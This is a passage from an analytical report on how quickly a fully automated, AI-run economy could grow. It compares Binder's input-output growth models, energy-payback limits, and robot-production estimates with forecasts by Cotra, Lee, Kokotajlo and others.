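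The cost of robots and computers barely slows growth. A robot that works almost continuously does about $260,000 of work a year at $30 an hour, so a $30,000 robot pays for itself in six weeks. Binder estimates that one server could do the thinking of more than 100 workers. If robots and computing cost ten times as much as he assumes, the growth rate falls from 0.79 to 0.46, and industry still doubles in a year and a half. The table shows how the growth rate falls as *The AI Industrial Explosion* adds costs and delays. Each row includes the costs and delays from the rows above it.

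| What the calculation includes | Plants keep their present hours | Plants run day and night, with normal downtime | Plants never stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| The cost of robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Twice as much capital for mining and fossil fuels | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Construction lags | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Ordinary saving | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

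Binder's main result is a growth rate of 0.59 a year, or a doubling time of 1.2 years. With ordinary saving, the rate is 0.32 a year and the doubling time is 2.2 years. Economists often model saving by assuming that people choose a growth rate of (*g* − *ρ*)/*η*, where *ρ* measures how impatient they are and *η* measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them. Setting *ρ* to 0.1 and *η* to 1.5 gives values close to all three results in the last row.

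Competition between countries could lead them to reinvest more. If two countries started at the same size and one reinvested everything, growing at 0.8 a year, while the other reinvested half, the first would produce about twice as much as the second after two years. A government that feared its rival might therefore reinvest far more than its citizens would choose.

### Metals and oil

Raw materials would slow growth only slightly. Miners would have to dig deeper and use poorer ores, which might double or triple the equipment needed per tonne of copper over the first several doublings. But mining is such a small part of the economy that this and similar increases for other metals would lower the growth rate by about 0.02.

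Oil is a bigger problem, because building four times today's capital would use up most of the remaining reserves. Coal reserves are large enough to continue, but burning coal on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate. Ignoring construction lags, an economy that ran on fossil fuels would grow at 0.79 a year, compared with 0.50 on nuclear power and 0.45 on solar power with batteries to run day and night. Binder's main result of 0.59 assumes that oil, gas and mining need twice as much capital as today, which slows growth much less than switching entirely to solar power. Binder says that an economy that gave up fossil fuels would take closer to two years than one to double.

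### Waiting for factories

Construction lags slow growth because a half-built factory produces nothing. In an economy that doubles every ten months, materials tied up for two years could otherwise have multiplied more than fivefold. The effective lag is about half the construction time because builders install materials throughout construction. If a factory takes six months to build, its materials are tied up for about three months on average.

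For a single industry, the effect is easy to calculate. Let *a* be the growth rate with no delay and *L* the lag in years. Today's new factories come from what the economy produced *L* years ago, when it was smaller by a factor of *e*^(−*gL*), so

*g* = *a* × *e*^(−*gL*).

If *a* is 0.8, a six-month lag lowers growth to about 0.59 and a two-year lag lowers it to about 0.38. Long lags also reduce the benefit of better machines. Doubling *a* to 1.6 would double growth if there were no lag, but with a two-year lag it would raise growth only from 0.38 to 0.54.

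Builders finished Tesla's Shanghai factory in 168 days, although most factories take one or two years. Binder thinks robot crews working day and night could finish large buildings in three to six months. For his main result, he assumes slightly more cautious average lags of six months for buildings and one month for equipment. With average lags of two years for buildings and six months for equipment, growth would fall from 0.79 to 0.46, before accounting for the extra costs of mining and fuel.

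### Starting from today's economy

A growth rate of 0.59 applies to an economy that has already reorganised itself around making machines. Today's economy mostly produces consumer goods and services, so its first doubling would take longer.

Binder estimates this delay with a simple model. Suppose the existing economy produces *Y* a year and invests a share *i* of it in a fully automated sector, which starts with nothing and reinvests everything it makes. The automated sector's capital, *K*, then grows each year by *gK* from its own production plus *iY* from outside. After *t* years it has reached

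*K* = (*iY*/*g*) × (*e*^(*gt*) − 1).

Total output has doubled when the automated sector alone produces *Y*. If each unit of yearly output needs *v* units of capital, this happens when *K* = *vY*. Solving for *t* gives

*t* = (1/*g*) × ln(1 + *gv*/*i*).

If *g* is 0.6 and *v* is 3, investing 13% of GDP, about what Americans now spend on buildings and equipment, gives a first doubling in about 4.5 years. Investing only 0.1% of GDP gives one in about 12.5 years. The wait is less than three times as long with less than a hundredth of the investment, because most of the investment soon comes from the automated sector itself. The growth rate matters more. If *g* were 0.3, the first doubling would take about seven years even with 13% of GDP.

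A *v* of 3 fits today's economy, including its houses and offices, but is too high for the automated sector. A sector that grows at 0.6 a year by reinvesting its output needs at most about 1.7 units of capital (1/0.6) for each unit of yearly output. Setting *v* to 1.7 shortens the first doubling from 4.5 years to 3.6.

Binder's full model covers 71 industries and calculates the fastest route from today's economy to the fastest-growing one without anyone's consumption falling. Output of machinery and metals doubles within months because the economy makes so little of them now. Electricity and other utilities take longest because they are already a large industry and need a lot of equipment to expand. Binder treats their output as the best single measure of the economy's size because all production needs energy. The table shows how long energy output takes to double if plants run day and night,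 with the time to quadruple in brackets.

| Largest share of GDP that the economy invests | No construction lag | Half-year lag | One-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 70% or more | 2.4 years (3.8) | 4.1 years (6.0) | 5.6 years (7.8) |
| 50% | 2.6 years (4.5) | 4.3 years (6.6) | 5.8 years (8.4) |
| 30% | 3.8 years (6.6) | 5.3 years (8.5) | 6.7 years (over 10) |

In the most plausible combinations, the first doubling takes four to five years and the next takes roughly half as long. Investing more than about 70% of GDP does not help, because the industries that make machines cannot expand any faster. Converting existing buildings and equipment would save a few months at most, since people still use most of them and some, such as houses, have little industrial use.

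The model assumes a planner who knows every industry's needs and always invests in the right one. Real investors would make mistakes and compete for the same machine tools, so Binder expects prices of physical goods to rise at first. But companies may already have built many robots and power stations by the time AI can do all human work, which would shorten the transition.

### Better use of existing methods

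Binder recalculated the growth rate for factories designed for robots, using changes that require no new inventions. The most certain gain comes from removing what exists only for human workers, such as offices, payroll departments and drivers' cabs. Doing this and building as fast as the best current projects would raise the growth rate to 0.88 per year, a doubling time of about nine and a half months.

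AI could also run every factory as well as the best ones. The top tenth of American plants produce at least 50% more than the average from the same inputs, but Binder thinks AI could close only about a third of that gap. That gain is far smaller than the threefold increase Davidson and Hadshar expect from better management. Their figure may be more accurate for output per worker, but once labour is nearly free, growth depends mainly on how much factories produce from their equipment and materials.

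Cheaper machines that last a few years would be a better investment than machines built to last for decades. If the economy doubles every year, it grows about a billion-fold during the life of a 30-year machine, so the machine is practically worthless long before it wears out. Binder also considers using more robot labour and less equipment. Together, these changes bring the growth rate to about 1.3 or 1.4.

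Some old production methods would become useful again. A steel mill in 1947 employed many more people than a modern one but needed less equipment per tonne of steel. The extra labour made it expensive when people did the work, but it could be the better choice if robots did. When Binder included American methods from 1947 to 2017 as options in the model, the growth rate rose to between 1.7 and 1.8 a year under the most favourable assumptions. His central range is 1 to 2 a year, or doubling every four to eight months.

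The higher figures are much less reliable than the main result because they depend on guesses about how flimsy a machine can be and on the assumption that a robot could follow a 1947 method as written. None of these calculations repeats the correction for scarcer raw materials.

An engineer who had made a similar estimate suggested another improvement: making everything smaller. Many industrial processes run five times as fast in a machine a fifth of the size. He calculated that a miniature economy could double in about five weeks and then build full-sized machines. Some processes, including those in ovens and electric motors, do not speed up this way.

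### Energy as a speed limit

Binder also calculated how fast an economy could grow with much better technology, starting with energy. A power source's energy payback time is how long it takes to produce the energy needed to build it. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 a day, its payback time is ten days. An economy that runs on such panels can grow by at most 10% a day, so it needs at least a week to double, even if nothing else needs energy.

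Today's solar power has a payback time of about 1.6 years, counting everything the industry buys. That limits growth to 0.64 a year and makes energy the slowest part of an all-electric economy.

Most of the material in a solar panel is there to help it survive 25 years outdoors. Binder designed a system to last only one year, with very thin panels and as little wiring as possible. Some of its parts are not yet in mass production, including solar cells made with perovskite, a material that absorbs light in a very thin layer. He allowed for decades of engineering progress but left out molecular manufacturing.

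The factories that make the panels need energy too. In a slowly growing economy this hardly matters, because each factory makes panels for decades. In a fast-growing one most factories are new, so the energy used to build them has produced few panels so far. The payback time therefore becomes *P* + *Bg*, where *P* is the payback time without factories and *B* measures how much energy goes into them. Since growth cannot exceed one divided by the payback time, the limit is the *g* for which

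*g* × (*P* + *Bg*) = 1.

For a system that sends power 1,000 kilometres and stores some for the night, *P* is 10.4 days and *B* is 154 days squared. Growth can then reach at most about 5.4% a day, a doubling time of 13 days. Including the time needed to process materials and build the factories raises the doubling time to 16 days.

| Solar power system | Payback time without factories | Shortest doubling time with factories and lags |
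|---|---|---|
| On site, no storage | 1.7 days | 9 days |
| On site, with storage | 4.3 days | 10 days |
| 1,000 kilometres away, no storage | 12.3 days | 23 days |
| 1,000 kilometres away, with storage | 10.4 days | 16 days |

Even if materials waited 12 days between steps, the doubling time would stay between about ten days and a month. This estimate supports Davidson and Hadshar's limit of days or weeks better than the examples of flies and rats do, because it is based on the materials an industrial system needs. But it covers only energy. If energy were free today, the growth rate of the whole economy would rise only from 1.15 to about 1.5, because machine tools and steel would become the limit. Binder thinks mining and metals could keep up with energy, but is less sure about robots and chips, which have much longer supply chains.

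### How many robots manufacturers could make

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) started from existing supply chains. They estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that production was doubling every six months. They distrust this trend because the numbers are tiny and most buyers want the robots for research or publicity. Production of robotic arms, which factories have used for decades, was about 570,000 and took eight years to double.

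Wartime production gives some indication of how a sudden rise in demand could affect growth. American production of fighter planes grew 1.25-fold a year before the country mobilised for the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year afterwards. Synthetic rubber took four years to grow from almost nothing into an industry, even with government money. In the most comparable cases, yearly growth became 1.4 to 2.2 times as fast. The same speed-up would make established kinds of robots double every 10 to 16 months.

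The first delay is building factories. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China if cost is not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries, although an existing car plant can switch to a new product in six to ten months. Making ten million humanoid robots a year would require about 20 factories the size of Tesla's plant in Texas. Building those factories would take 40,000 people and running them up to 120,000, neither of which is a large workforce for a world industry.

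Gears are a more serious problem. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 precision reducers, which turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into a slow, strong one. A typical design uses six of one kind, and the world makes about three million of that kind a year, enough for 500,000 robots if nobody else bought any. More dexterous hands could triple the number of reducers each robot needs. Denain and Rivière think reducer production could grow 10- to 30-fold by 2030 if demand suddenly soared, since reducers are much easier to make than chips.

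They then suppose demand takes off at the end of 2027. Three years later, manufacturers could clearly make 1.5 to 3 million humanoid robots a year, and 5 to 10 million is plausible. More than 15 million would take unusual luck.

Binder's model has about 20 million robots in use after four years and hundreds of millions after eight. If production reached 5 to 10 million a year after three years and then doubled in the next year, the total after four years would be roughly 10 to 25 million, which is consistent with Binder's figure. If production reached only 1.5 to 3 million a year before doubling, the total would be about 4 to 8 million, so the two studies agree only if the expansion goes well. Denain and Rivière assume that people run the factories and leave out the effect of robots building robots. Both simplifications would matter more after 2030, when Binder's robots multiply fastest.

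### What the calculations leave out

Someone who reposted Moorhouse's podcast interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), commented that Binder's analyses "show an industrial explosion is possible, but say very little about its likelihood". This criticism is fair, because input-output tables can show how fast an economy could grow if machines did all the work, but not whether or when machines will be able to do it. *The AI Industrial Explosion* partly accepts this, since it argues that economists who predict slow growth are really predicting that full automation won't happen.

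The calculations also leave out the first part of the interval, the time needed to develop good robots, which comes before Binder's four or five years. Binder expects this time to be short, because an AI that can do every remote job already needs real-time control and a good understanding of physical space. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for half a century, but they lacked the ability to see and think.

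Binder thinks growth would continue for some time even if a few tasks still needed people, because workers from automated jobs could take over those tasks. If people did only one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran out of workers. This works for jobs most people can learn quickly, but much less well for the chip engineers in Lee's example, whom a million former drivers could not replace within a year. An input-output table lists what a chip factory buys, but the knowledge of its staff appears only as wages, which the calculation then replaces with the cost of robots and computing.

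Readers of *The AI Industrial Explosion* raised chips as a possible bottleneck for the same reason. Binder, commenting as djbinder, replied that chip factories would be only a small part of the economy's capital, and that companies could make up for long delays by building more of them. He added that he had not looked into it in detail and that a bottleneck might be hidden inside a broader industry in his tables. He assumes that developers have already finished the research needed to create AI and robot workers, and that an AI worker needs about as much computing as a human brain. If it needed 1,000 times as much, growth could be a lot slower until the technology improved.

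Yudkowsky argued to Christiano that governments might refuse to permit the mines, power lines and factories. Binder replies that a country that allowed them would soon be much richer than one that did not, so some country would allow them. That is a good argument against a permanent ban, but delays could still last years. Binder calls a few years of slow adoption "a rounding error" compared with the uncertainty about whether human-level AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050, but a few years is a large difference in the time between superhuman AI researchers and decisive technology. If permits and retraining took three years, energy output would double after about seven years instead of four.

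## Published forecasts and the assumptions that move them

Most forecasters estimate the whole interval by judgement rather than calculating it step by step, and their estimates range from about a year to half a century. The estimates differ partly because forecasters define the interval by different events.

### How soon AI could run its own supply chain

In its essay, Epoch AI quotes Cotra's estimate of "a year or two" to reach technologies such as nanotechnology. In an interview with 80,000 Hours recorded in October 2025, she gave a similar estimate for a more modest end point. She expected top-human-expert-dominating AI in the early 2030s. "Maybe within a year, maybe within a couple years" after that, she said, such AIs could control enough robots to make more of themselves, running and repairing the chip factories and gathering the raw materials. She was very unsure how hard the physical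 part would be.

A supply chain like this does not need nanotechnology. Cotra writes in Planned Obsolescence that AIs might "eventually" run on microscopic machines that copy themselves within hours, after the AIs have gone far beyond human science. A forecaster who expects nanotechnology within the same year or two has to assume either that it follows the robots almost at once or that AIs develop it directly in laboratories.

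In 2026 Cotra also put dates on her parity milestones, the points at which losing the AIs would slow a sector more than losing the humans. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, which Ryan Greenblatt wrote for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives her medians as early 2030 for AI research and mid-2032 for AI production, about two and a half years apart. Greenblatt's own medians for two similar milestones are early 2031 and late 2034. His later milestone is more demanding than Cotra's because it also covers research in fields such as materials and biotechnology, as well as winning wars.

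Greenblatt's later milestone comes closest of the dated forecasts to a decisive physical technology. However, parity only compares AIs with humans, so a country could reach it with fairly few automated factories and still be unable to outgrow any other country.

The gap between two medians also overstates the wait, as it did with Lifland's dates. Greenblatt's medians for research parity and for top-human-expert-dominating AI are about 3.5 years apart, but if research parity comes before 2035, his median for the time between them is about 1.75 years. If the same ratio applied to the production milestones, the wait would be a little over a year for Cotra and about two years for Greenblatt. That would fit what Cotra said on the podcast, though the ratio may well differ for physical work.

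Lee expects a self-sufficient AI population much later than Cotra does, if at all. In January 2026 Cotra thought one might exist within five years. In their conversation, Lee puts the chance of one within 20 years at less than 10%, and the chance that there will never be one at 10% to 20%. His scepticism comes from years of reporting on robots. About six years before the conversation, he wrote that small delivery robots seemed about to appear everywhere, since they worked well and needed no breakthrough. The company that makes them has grown a lot, but most places still have none. He suspects that repair costs, low profit margins and slow engineering held them back.

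Cotra thinks the main reason humanoid robots are not very useful yet is the AI that controls them. If she is right, better AI could improve robots that already exist. Lee thinks the robots' hands are much worse than human ones and that the robots break down too often. An economy with 100 million robots has to replace 10 million a year if each lasts ten years, but more than five billion a year if each lasts a week.

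Lee expects the move from a working prototype to between 100 million and a billion affordable robots to take 10 to 20 years. Ordinary manufacturing growth gives a similar figure. Increasing production from the roughly 16,000 humanoid robots of 2025 to 100 million a year would take 12.6 doublings, or 10 to 17 years at Denain and Rivière's 10 to 16 months per doubling. At the recent, faster pace, it would take just over six years.

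How many robots AI needs therefore matters as much as how fast companies can make them. At the slower pace, production would reach a million robots a year in only five to eight years. Cotra accepts that an AI civilisation of reasonable size would need millions of bodies, but thinks perhaps only thousands of them would have to be human.

### A robot economy in a year

Kokotajlo expects AI to become superintelligent while most people are still doing their jobs much as they do now, because he thinks companies will automate AI research before other work. He expects AI to run into the limits of the physical world only after it is superintelligent. Cotra expects weaker AI to have changed the world considerably by the time AI outperforms every expert.

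In AI 2027, the robot economy takes about a year to build after superintelligence arrives. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that the forecasters started from how fast countries had converted their industries in wartime and guessed that superintelligent managers could do it about five times as fast. The AIs would buy car factories and convert them to make robots. At first they would also direct millions of human workers.

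Kokotajlo bases the factor of five on differences between human managers. The best industrialists build factories much faster than average ones, and Elon Musk builds them perhaps twice as fast as other leading industrialists. He takes this as a sign that nobody is close to a limit, so a superintelligence should be at least twice as fast as Musk. This is a reasonable argument that wartime speed is not a maximum, but it only weakly supports a factor of five. The gap between good and average managers may come from avoiding mistakes, and even a manager who makes no mistakes has to wait for concrete to set.

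If output grew five times as fast as American wartime fighter production, it would double every seven weeks and rise 170-fold in a year. Even the fastest builders need months to finish a new factory, so most of the early growth would have to come from existing ones. At five times the speed Denain and Rivière expect, converting a car plant would take five to nine weeks. On these numbers, Kokotajlo's one-year timeline is possible if conversion speeds up as much as he guesses and the supply of parts keeps pace.

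Kokotajlo told the interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, that lobbying, regulation and slow adoption would delay the expansion "enormously," which was why it took a whole year in the scenario. As an upper limit, again based on living things, he thinks a robot economy could double every few weeks or possibly every few hours.

### A thousandfold rise in energy use

In an online discussion in 2023, one participant put the chance of a thousandfold rise in energy consumption within 10 to 20 years at less than 0.1%. Another thought that large-scale fusion power or even Dyson spheres were quite plausible less than five years after artificial general intelligence, if policy did not restrict growth.

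The sceptic argued that energy use had risen only about tenfold in the past century and had never doubled in much less than 18 years, and that a power plant takes five to ten years to build. At a thousand times today's consumption, known reserves of oil, gas and coal would last about three months instead of 250 years. Collecting that much energy in space would take a disc of solar panels wider than the Moon.

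People who expect fast growth replied that the sceptic had not addressed their reason, which was that superintelligent AIs directing a whole country might design an economy that grows much faster than any before it.

A thousandfold rise in energy use is about ten doublings, so it takes 20 years if energy use doubles every two years and five years if it doubles every six months. In Binder's model, with a half-year construction lag and half of output reinvested, energy output doubles after 4.3 years and again 2.3 years later. If each of the remaining eight doublings took 1.2 years, which is his main result for an economy that reinvests everything, the total would be about 16 years. If each took two years because the economy had given up fossil fuels, the total would be about 23.

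The sceptic's 0.1% therefore looks far too low if machines can do all human work at the start of the period. Binder gets close to a thousandfold rise in 20 years without any new technology. History is a poor guide here because the workforce never doubled along with the power stations. But the objection about fuel is a good one. By the figures participants quoted, the Earth receives about 8,500 times as much energy from sunlight as people use, so a thousandfold rise would take roughly an eighth of it. Solar farms on the ground could hardly collect that much, so the last few doublings would probably need fusion or panels in space.

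The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* assumes growth almost as fast before superintelligence exists. Its main scenario, Plan A, is a recommendation in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. World GDP still grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, and would grow more if governments did not limit AI progress and robot production. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes the economy as roughly doubling every year, with only 8% of Americans in paid work by the mid-2030s. That is faster growth than *AI 2040* gives, because doubling every year would produce about a thousandfold rise in ten years, while a 200-fold rise requires doubling about every 16 months.

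Binder's model, with the same lag and savings as before, has energy output rising only about 30-fold over the first ten years. Plan A could be faster because its technology improves during the decade and companies may already have many robots when it starts. GDP and energy use are also different measures. Still, 200-fold growth under strict limits is optimistic.

Plan A also reverses the usual order by putting industrial growth before superintelligence. If industry grows 200-fold first, a country could outgrow its rivals with AI that is only as good as human experts. In that case, the software stage would not affect when the interval ends.

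One reader doubted that such growth was realistic because it requires investors who keep funding data centres until AI earns enough, no years-long shortages of electricity or memory chips, and robots reliable enough to build power plants and mines. A defender of the scenario answered that the shortages are real but too mild to prevent the growth, and that if AI is close to automating its own research, it is probably also close to controlling capable robots. The two may well be related, but that argument still allows a gap of several years between them. Another reader, who had worked in factories, said that even folding sheet metal is a very hard problem for machine learning, and that an industrial robotics company founded today might not mature until 2040.

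### Matching the start and end points

Cotra told 80,000 Hours of a panel where about seven of ten people expected AI to be able to do everything humans can by 2030. Eight of the ten also expected AI to create more jobs than it destroyed over the next ten years. When she asked some of them how both could be true, they dropped that definition and said that AGI more or less existed already. Comparing forecasts of the interval likewise requires checking whether forecasters keep to their stated definitions.

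| Forecast | Start | End | Time or probability | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, quoted in 2026 | Large population of superhuman AI agents | Technologies such as nanotechnology | One to two years | Judgement |
| Cotra, October 2025 | AI better than every expert at remote work | AIs and robots that can make more of themselves | About one to two years | Judgement |
| Cotra, 2026 | Parity in AI research, early 2030 | Parity in AI production, mid-2032 | 2.5 years between medians | Judgement |
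| Greenblatt, 2026 | Parity in AI research, early 2031 | Parity in AI production and war, late 2034 | Almost four years between medians | Judgement |
| Cotra, January 2026 | Date of forecast | Self-sufficient AI | More likely than not within ten years | Judgement |
| Lee, 2026 | Date of forecast | Self-sufficient AI | Median of 50 years | Experience of earlier robots |
| Kokotajlo, 2025 | Superintelligence | Large robot economy | About one year | Wartime industry, sped up fivefold |
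| Sceptic, 2023 | Not specified | Thousandfold energy use | Below 0.1% within 10 to 20 years | Historical growth and fuel reserves |
| Sceptic's opponent, 2023 | Artificial general intelligence | Large-scale fusion or Dyson spheres | "Quite plausible" within five years | Argument from very fast growth |
| *AI 2040*, 2026 | 2030 | 200-fold world GDP | Ten years | Economic model for a recommended scenario |
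| MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025 | Soon after AI matches human researchers | A century of technological progress | More likely than not within ten years | Growth equation and judgement |

Cotra's forecast of one to two years is compatible with Binder's model, in which energy output takes four to five years to double. A supply chain that can reproduce itself may be tiny compared with the world economy, and could exist years before energy output doubles. Differing definitions also explain a little of the dispute over energy. The sceptic could accept a few large fusion plants within five years, because they would add only a small fraction to world energy use. But no change of definition reconciles the sceptic's view with a complete Dyson sphere, which would collect about 20 trillion times as much energy as people use now.

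Cotra and Lee still disagree when they use the same definition. Lee would not be surprised if AI had the necessary mental abilities within ten years, so most of his 50-year estimate is the time from capable AI to enough capable robots. Cotra estimates that this step would take a year or two.

### Changing one assumption at a time

Binder's model shows how much the build-out depends on an economic assumption, the savings rate, and a technical one, the construction lag.

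| Change in the model | First doubling of energy output |
|---|---|
| Savings fall from 50% to 30% of GDP, with a half-year lag | From 4.3 to 5.3 years |
| Lag rises from zero to one year, with savings of 50% | From 2.6 to 5.8 years |
| Lag rises from half a year to one year, with savings of 50% | From 4.3 to 5.8 years |
| Plants keep their present hours instead of running day and night, with no lag and no limit on savings | From 2.4 to 4.3 years |

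Going from no lag to a one-year lag adds 3.2 years, while the fall in savings adds one year. This comparison exaggerates the effect of the technical assumption, because building a factory always takes some time. Going from a more realistic half-year lag to a one-year lag adds 1.5 years.

Over many doublings, the assumed saving rate matters much more than construction lags. Binder's growth rate before lags is 0.70 a year, at which ten doublings, or a roughly thousandfold expansion, would take 9.9 years. Lags lower the rate to 0.59 and lengthen the expansion to 11.7 years. If people also save at ordinary rates, growth falls to 0.32 and the expansion takes 21.7 years. Engineers' estimates of building times therefore matter more if a country needs only one or two doublings to overpower its rivals, while the share of output it reinvests matters more if it needs a thousandfold lead.

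A new technology also needs research. For example, if the software stage takes nine months, as in the AI 2027 forecasters' median, and physical R&D then takes 2.1 to 10.1 years, the total is 2.9 to 10.9 years. The R&D range comes from the earlier results for a 20-year programme, half of it physical work, with AI that thinks 100 times as fast as people. The next table starts from the middle case, in which physical work goes twice as fast, and changes one assumption in each row.

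| Assumption changed | Software stage plus physical R&D |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 years |
| Software stage takes three months | 5.4 years |
| Software stage takes five years | 10.1 years |
| AI thinks a million times as fast as people | 5.8 years |
| Physical work goes no faster than now | 10.9 years |
| Physical work goes five times as fast | 2.9 years |
| Physical work is 20% of the programme | 2.9 years |
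| Physical work is 80% of the programme | 8.8 years |

The total does not depend on the economy's growth rate, because money cannot shorten a series of experiments that must be done in sequence. It also hardly depends on how fast AI thinks. All the inputs are illustrative, and every figure in the table would be smaller if the AI needed fewer experiments.

The two stages can also overlap. If human scientists continue the programme at their usual pace during the nine months of software progress, the middle case falls from 5.9 years to 5.7. If the software stage took five years, the scientists would finish a quarter of the programme before superintelligence arrived, and the total would fall from 10.1 years to 8.8.

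### When software or automation matters more

Lifland's 80th percentile for the time from an automated coder to superintelligence is about ten years. If the software stage took that long and the physical programme had to wait for it, the middle case would total 15.1 years, two-thirds of it software. The returns to software research, a parameter from growth models, would then affect the total more than laboratory speed.

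If the first superhuman AI researchers were also good at chemistry and engineering and could already direct laboratories, the programme would take 5.1 years, no matter how slowly AI improved after that. A slow software stage delays physical technology only if the technology needs abilities that early systems lack. A complete molecular factory plausibly needs such abilities, but ordinary robots and solar panels are much less likely to.

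The main risk of delay to industrial growth is that robots able to do every job arrive late. If they arrive 15 years after the first superhuman AI researcher, then with savings of 50% and a half-year construction lag, energy output would double 19.3 years after that researcher. A one-year lag would raise this to 20.8 years, only 8% longer. Most of the interval would depend on robot hands, sensors and reliability, which neither the savings rate nor the construction lag represents.

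### How far to trust judgement

The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027* by repeatedly asking what would happen next, often throwing a draft away and starting again, and admits that "much of this is guesswork". The approach has done well on software. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* calls Kokotajlo's forecasts for 2021 to 2025 eerily accurate, and credits *AI 2027* with predicting the rapid spread of coding agents in early 2026.

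Other skilled forecasters have recently been too cautious. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that by the end of the year the best AI would succeed about half the time at software tasks that take people 24 hours. She writes in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* that by early March her forecast seemed clearly too low. Greenblatt raised his probability that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a little under 30%. Redwood Research quotes him calling his guesses "pretty reflectively unstable".

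Forecasters who share a model can disagree widely about one of its inputs. With Kokotajlo's parameters, the model's date for the automated coder is June 2028. Lifland, in an exchange published by the AI Futures Project, replaced two of those parameters with his own. Lengthening the current doubling time of AI's time horizon from 4 months to 4.5 moved the date to October 2028. Raising the time horizon that an automated coder needs from one year to 125 years then moved it to December 2029. That 125-fold increase is about seven doublings, which would take 31 months at a constant pace. It added only 14 months because progress speeds up in the model. The start of the interval is therefore less sensitive to some guesses than it first appears.

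These successes and errors are weak evidence about forecasts for factories and laboratories. Forecasters can check a predicted test score within months, but nobody can yet check a forecast of how fast superhuman AI will develop physical technology. The few older predictions about physical technology that people can check were too optimistic. The Nanofactory Collaboration missed its target for 2023, and Lee was wrong about delivery robots. Two cases prove little, and both concern work done without superhuman AI, but they are a reason not to assume that a forecaster with a good record on software will be as accurate about the physical world.

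The fast forecasts are also only partly independent of each other. Greenblatt uses Cotra's definition of parity, Cotra uses Greenblatt's term for AI that outperforms every expert, and she recommends Davidson's work on the feedback from AI to chip production. These forecasts could therefore agree and still share a mistake about robots.

Cotra and Lee suggest evidence that could settle part of their dispute within two or three years. Both would watch how many humanoid robots companies make and how capable the robots become. Lee would look especially at their cost and ease of repair. Cotra would also like someone to count the people still needed across the whole AI supply chain, from mines to chip factories. She guesses the number is now in the tens of millions. If robots improve quickly but companies still build very few humanoids, Lee will take it as a sign that people are doing work machines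 cannot easily take over.
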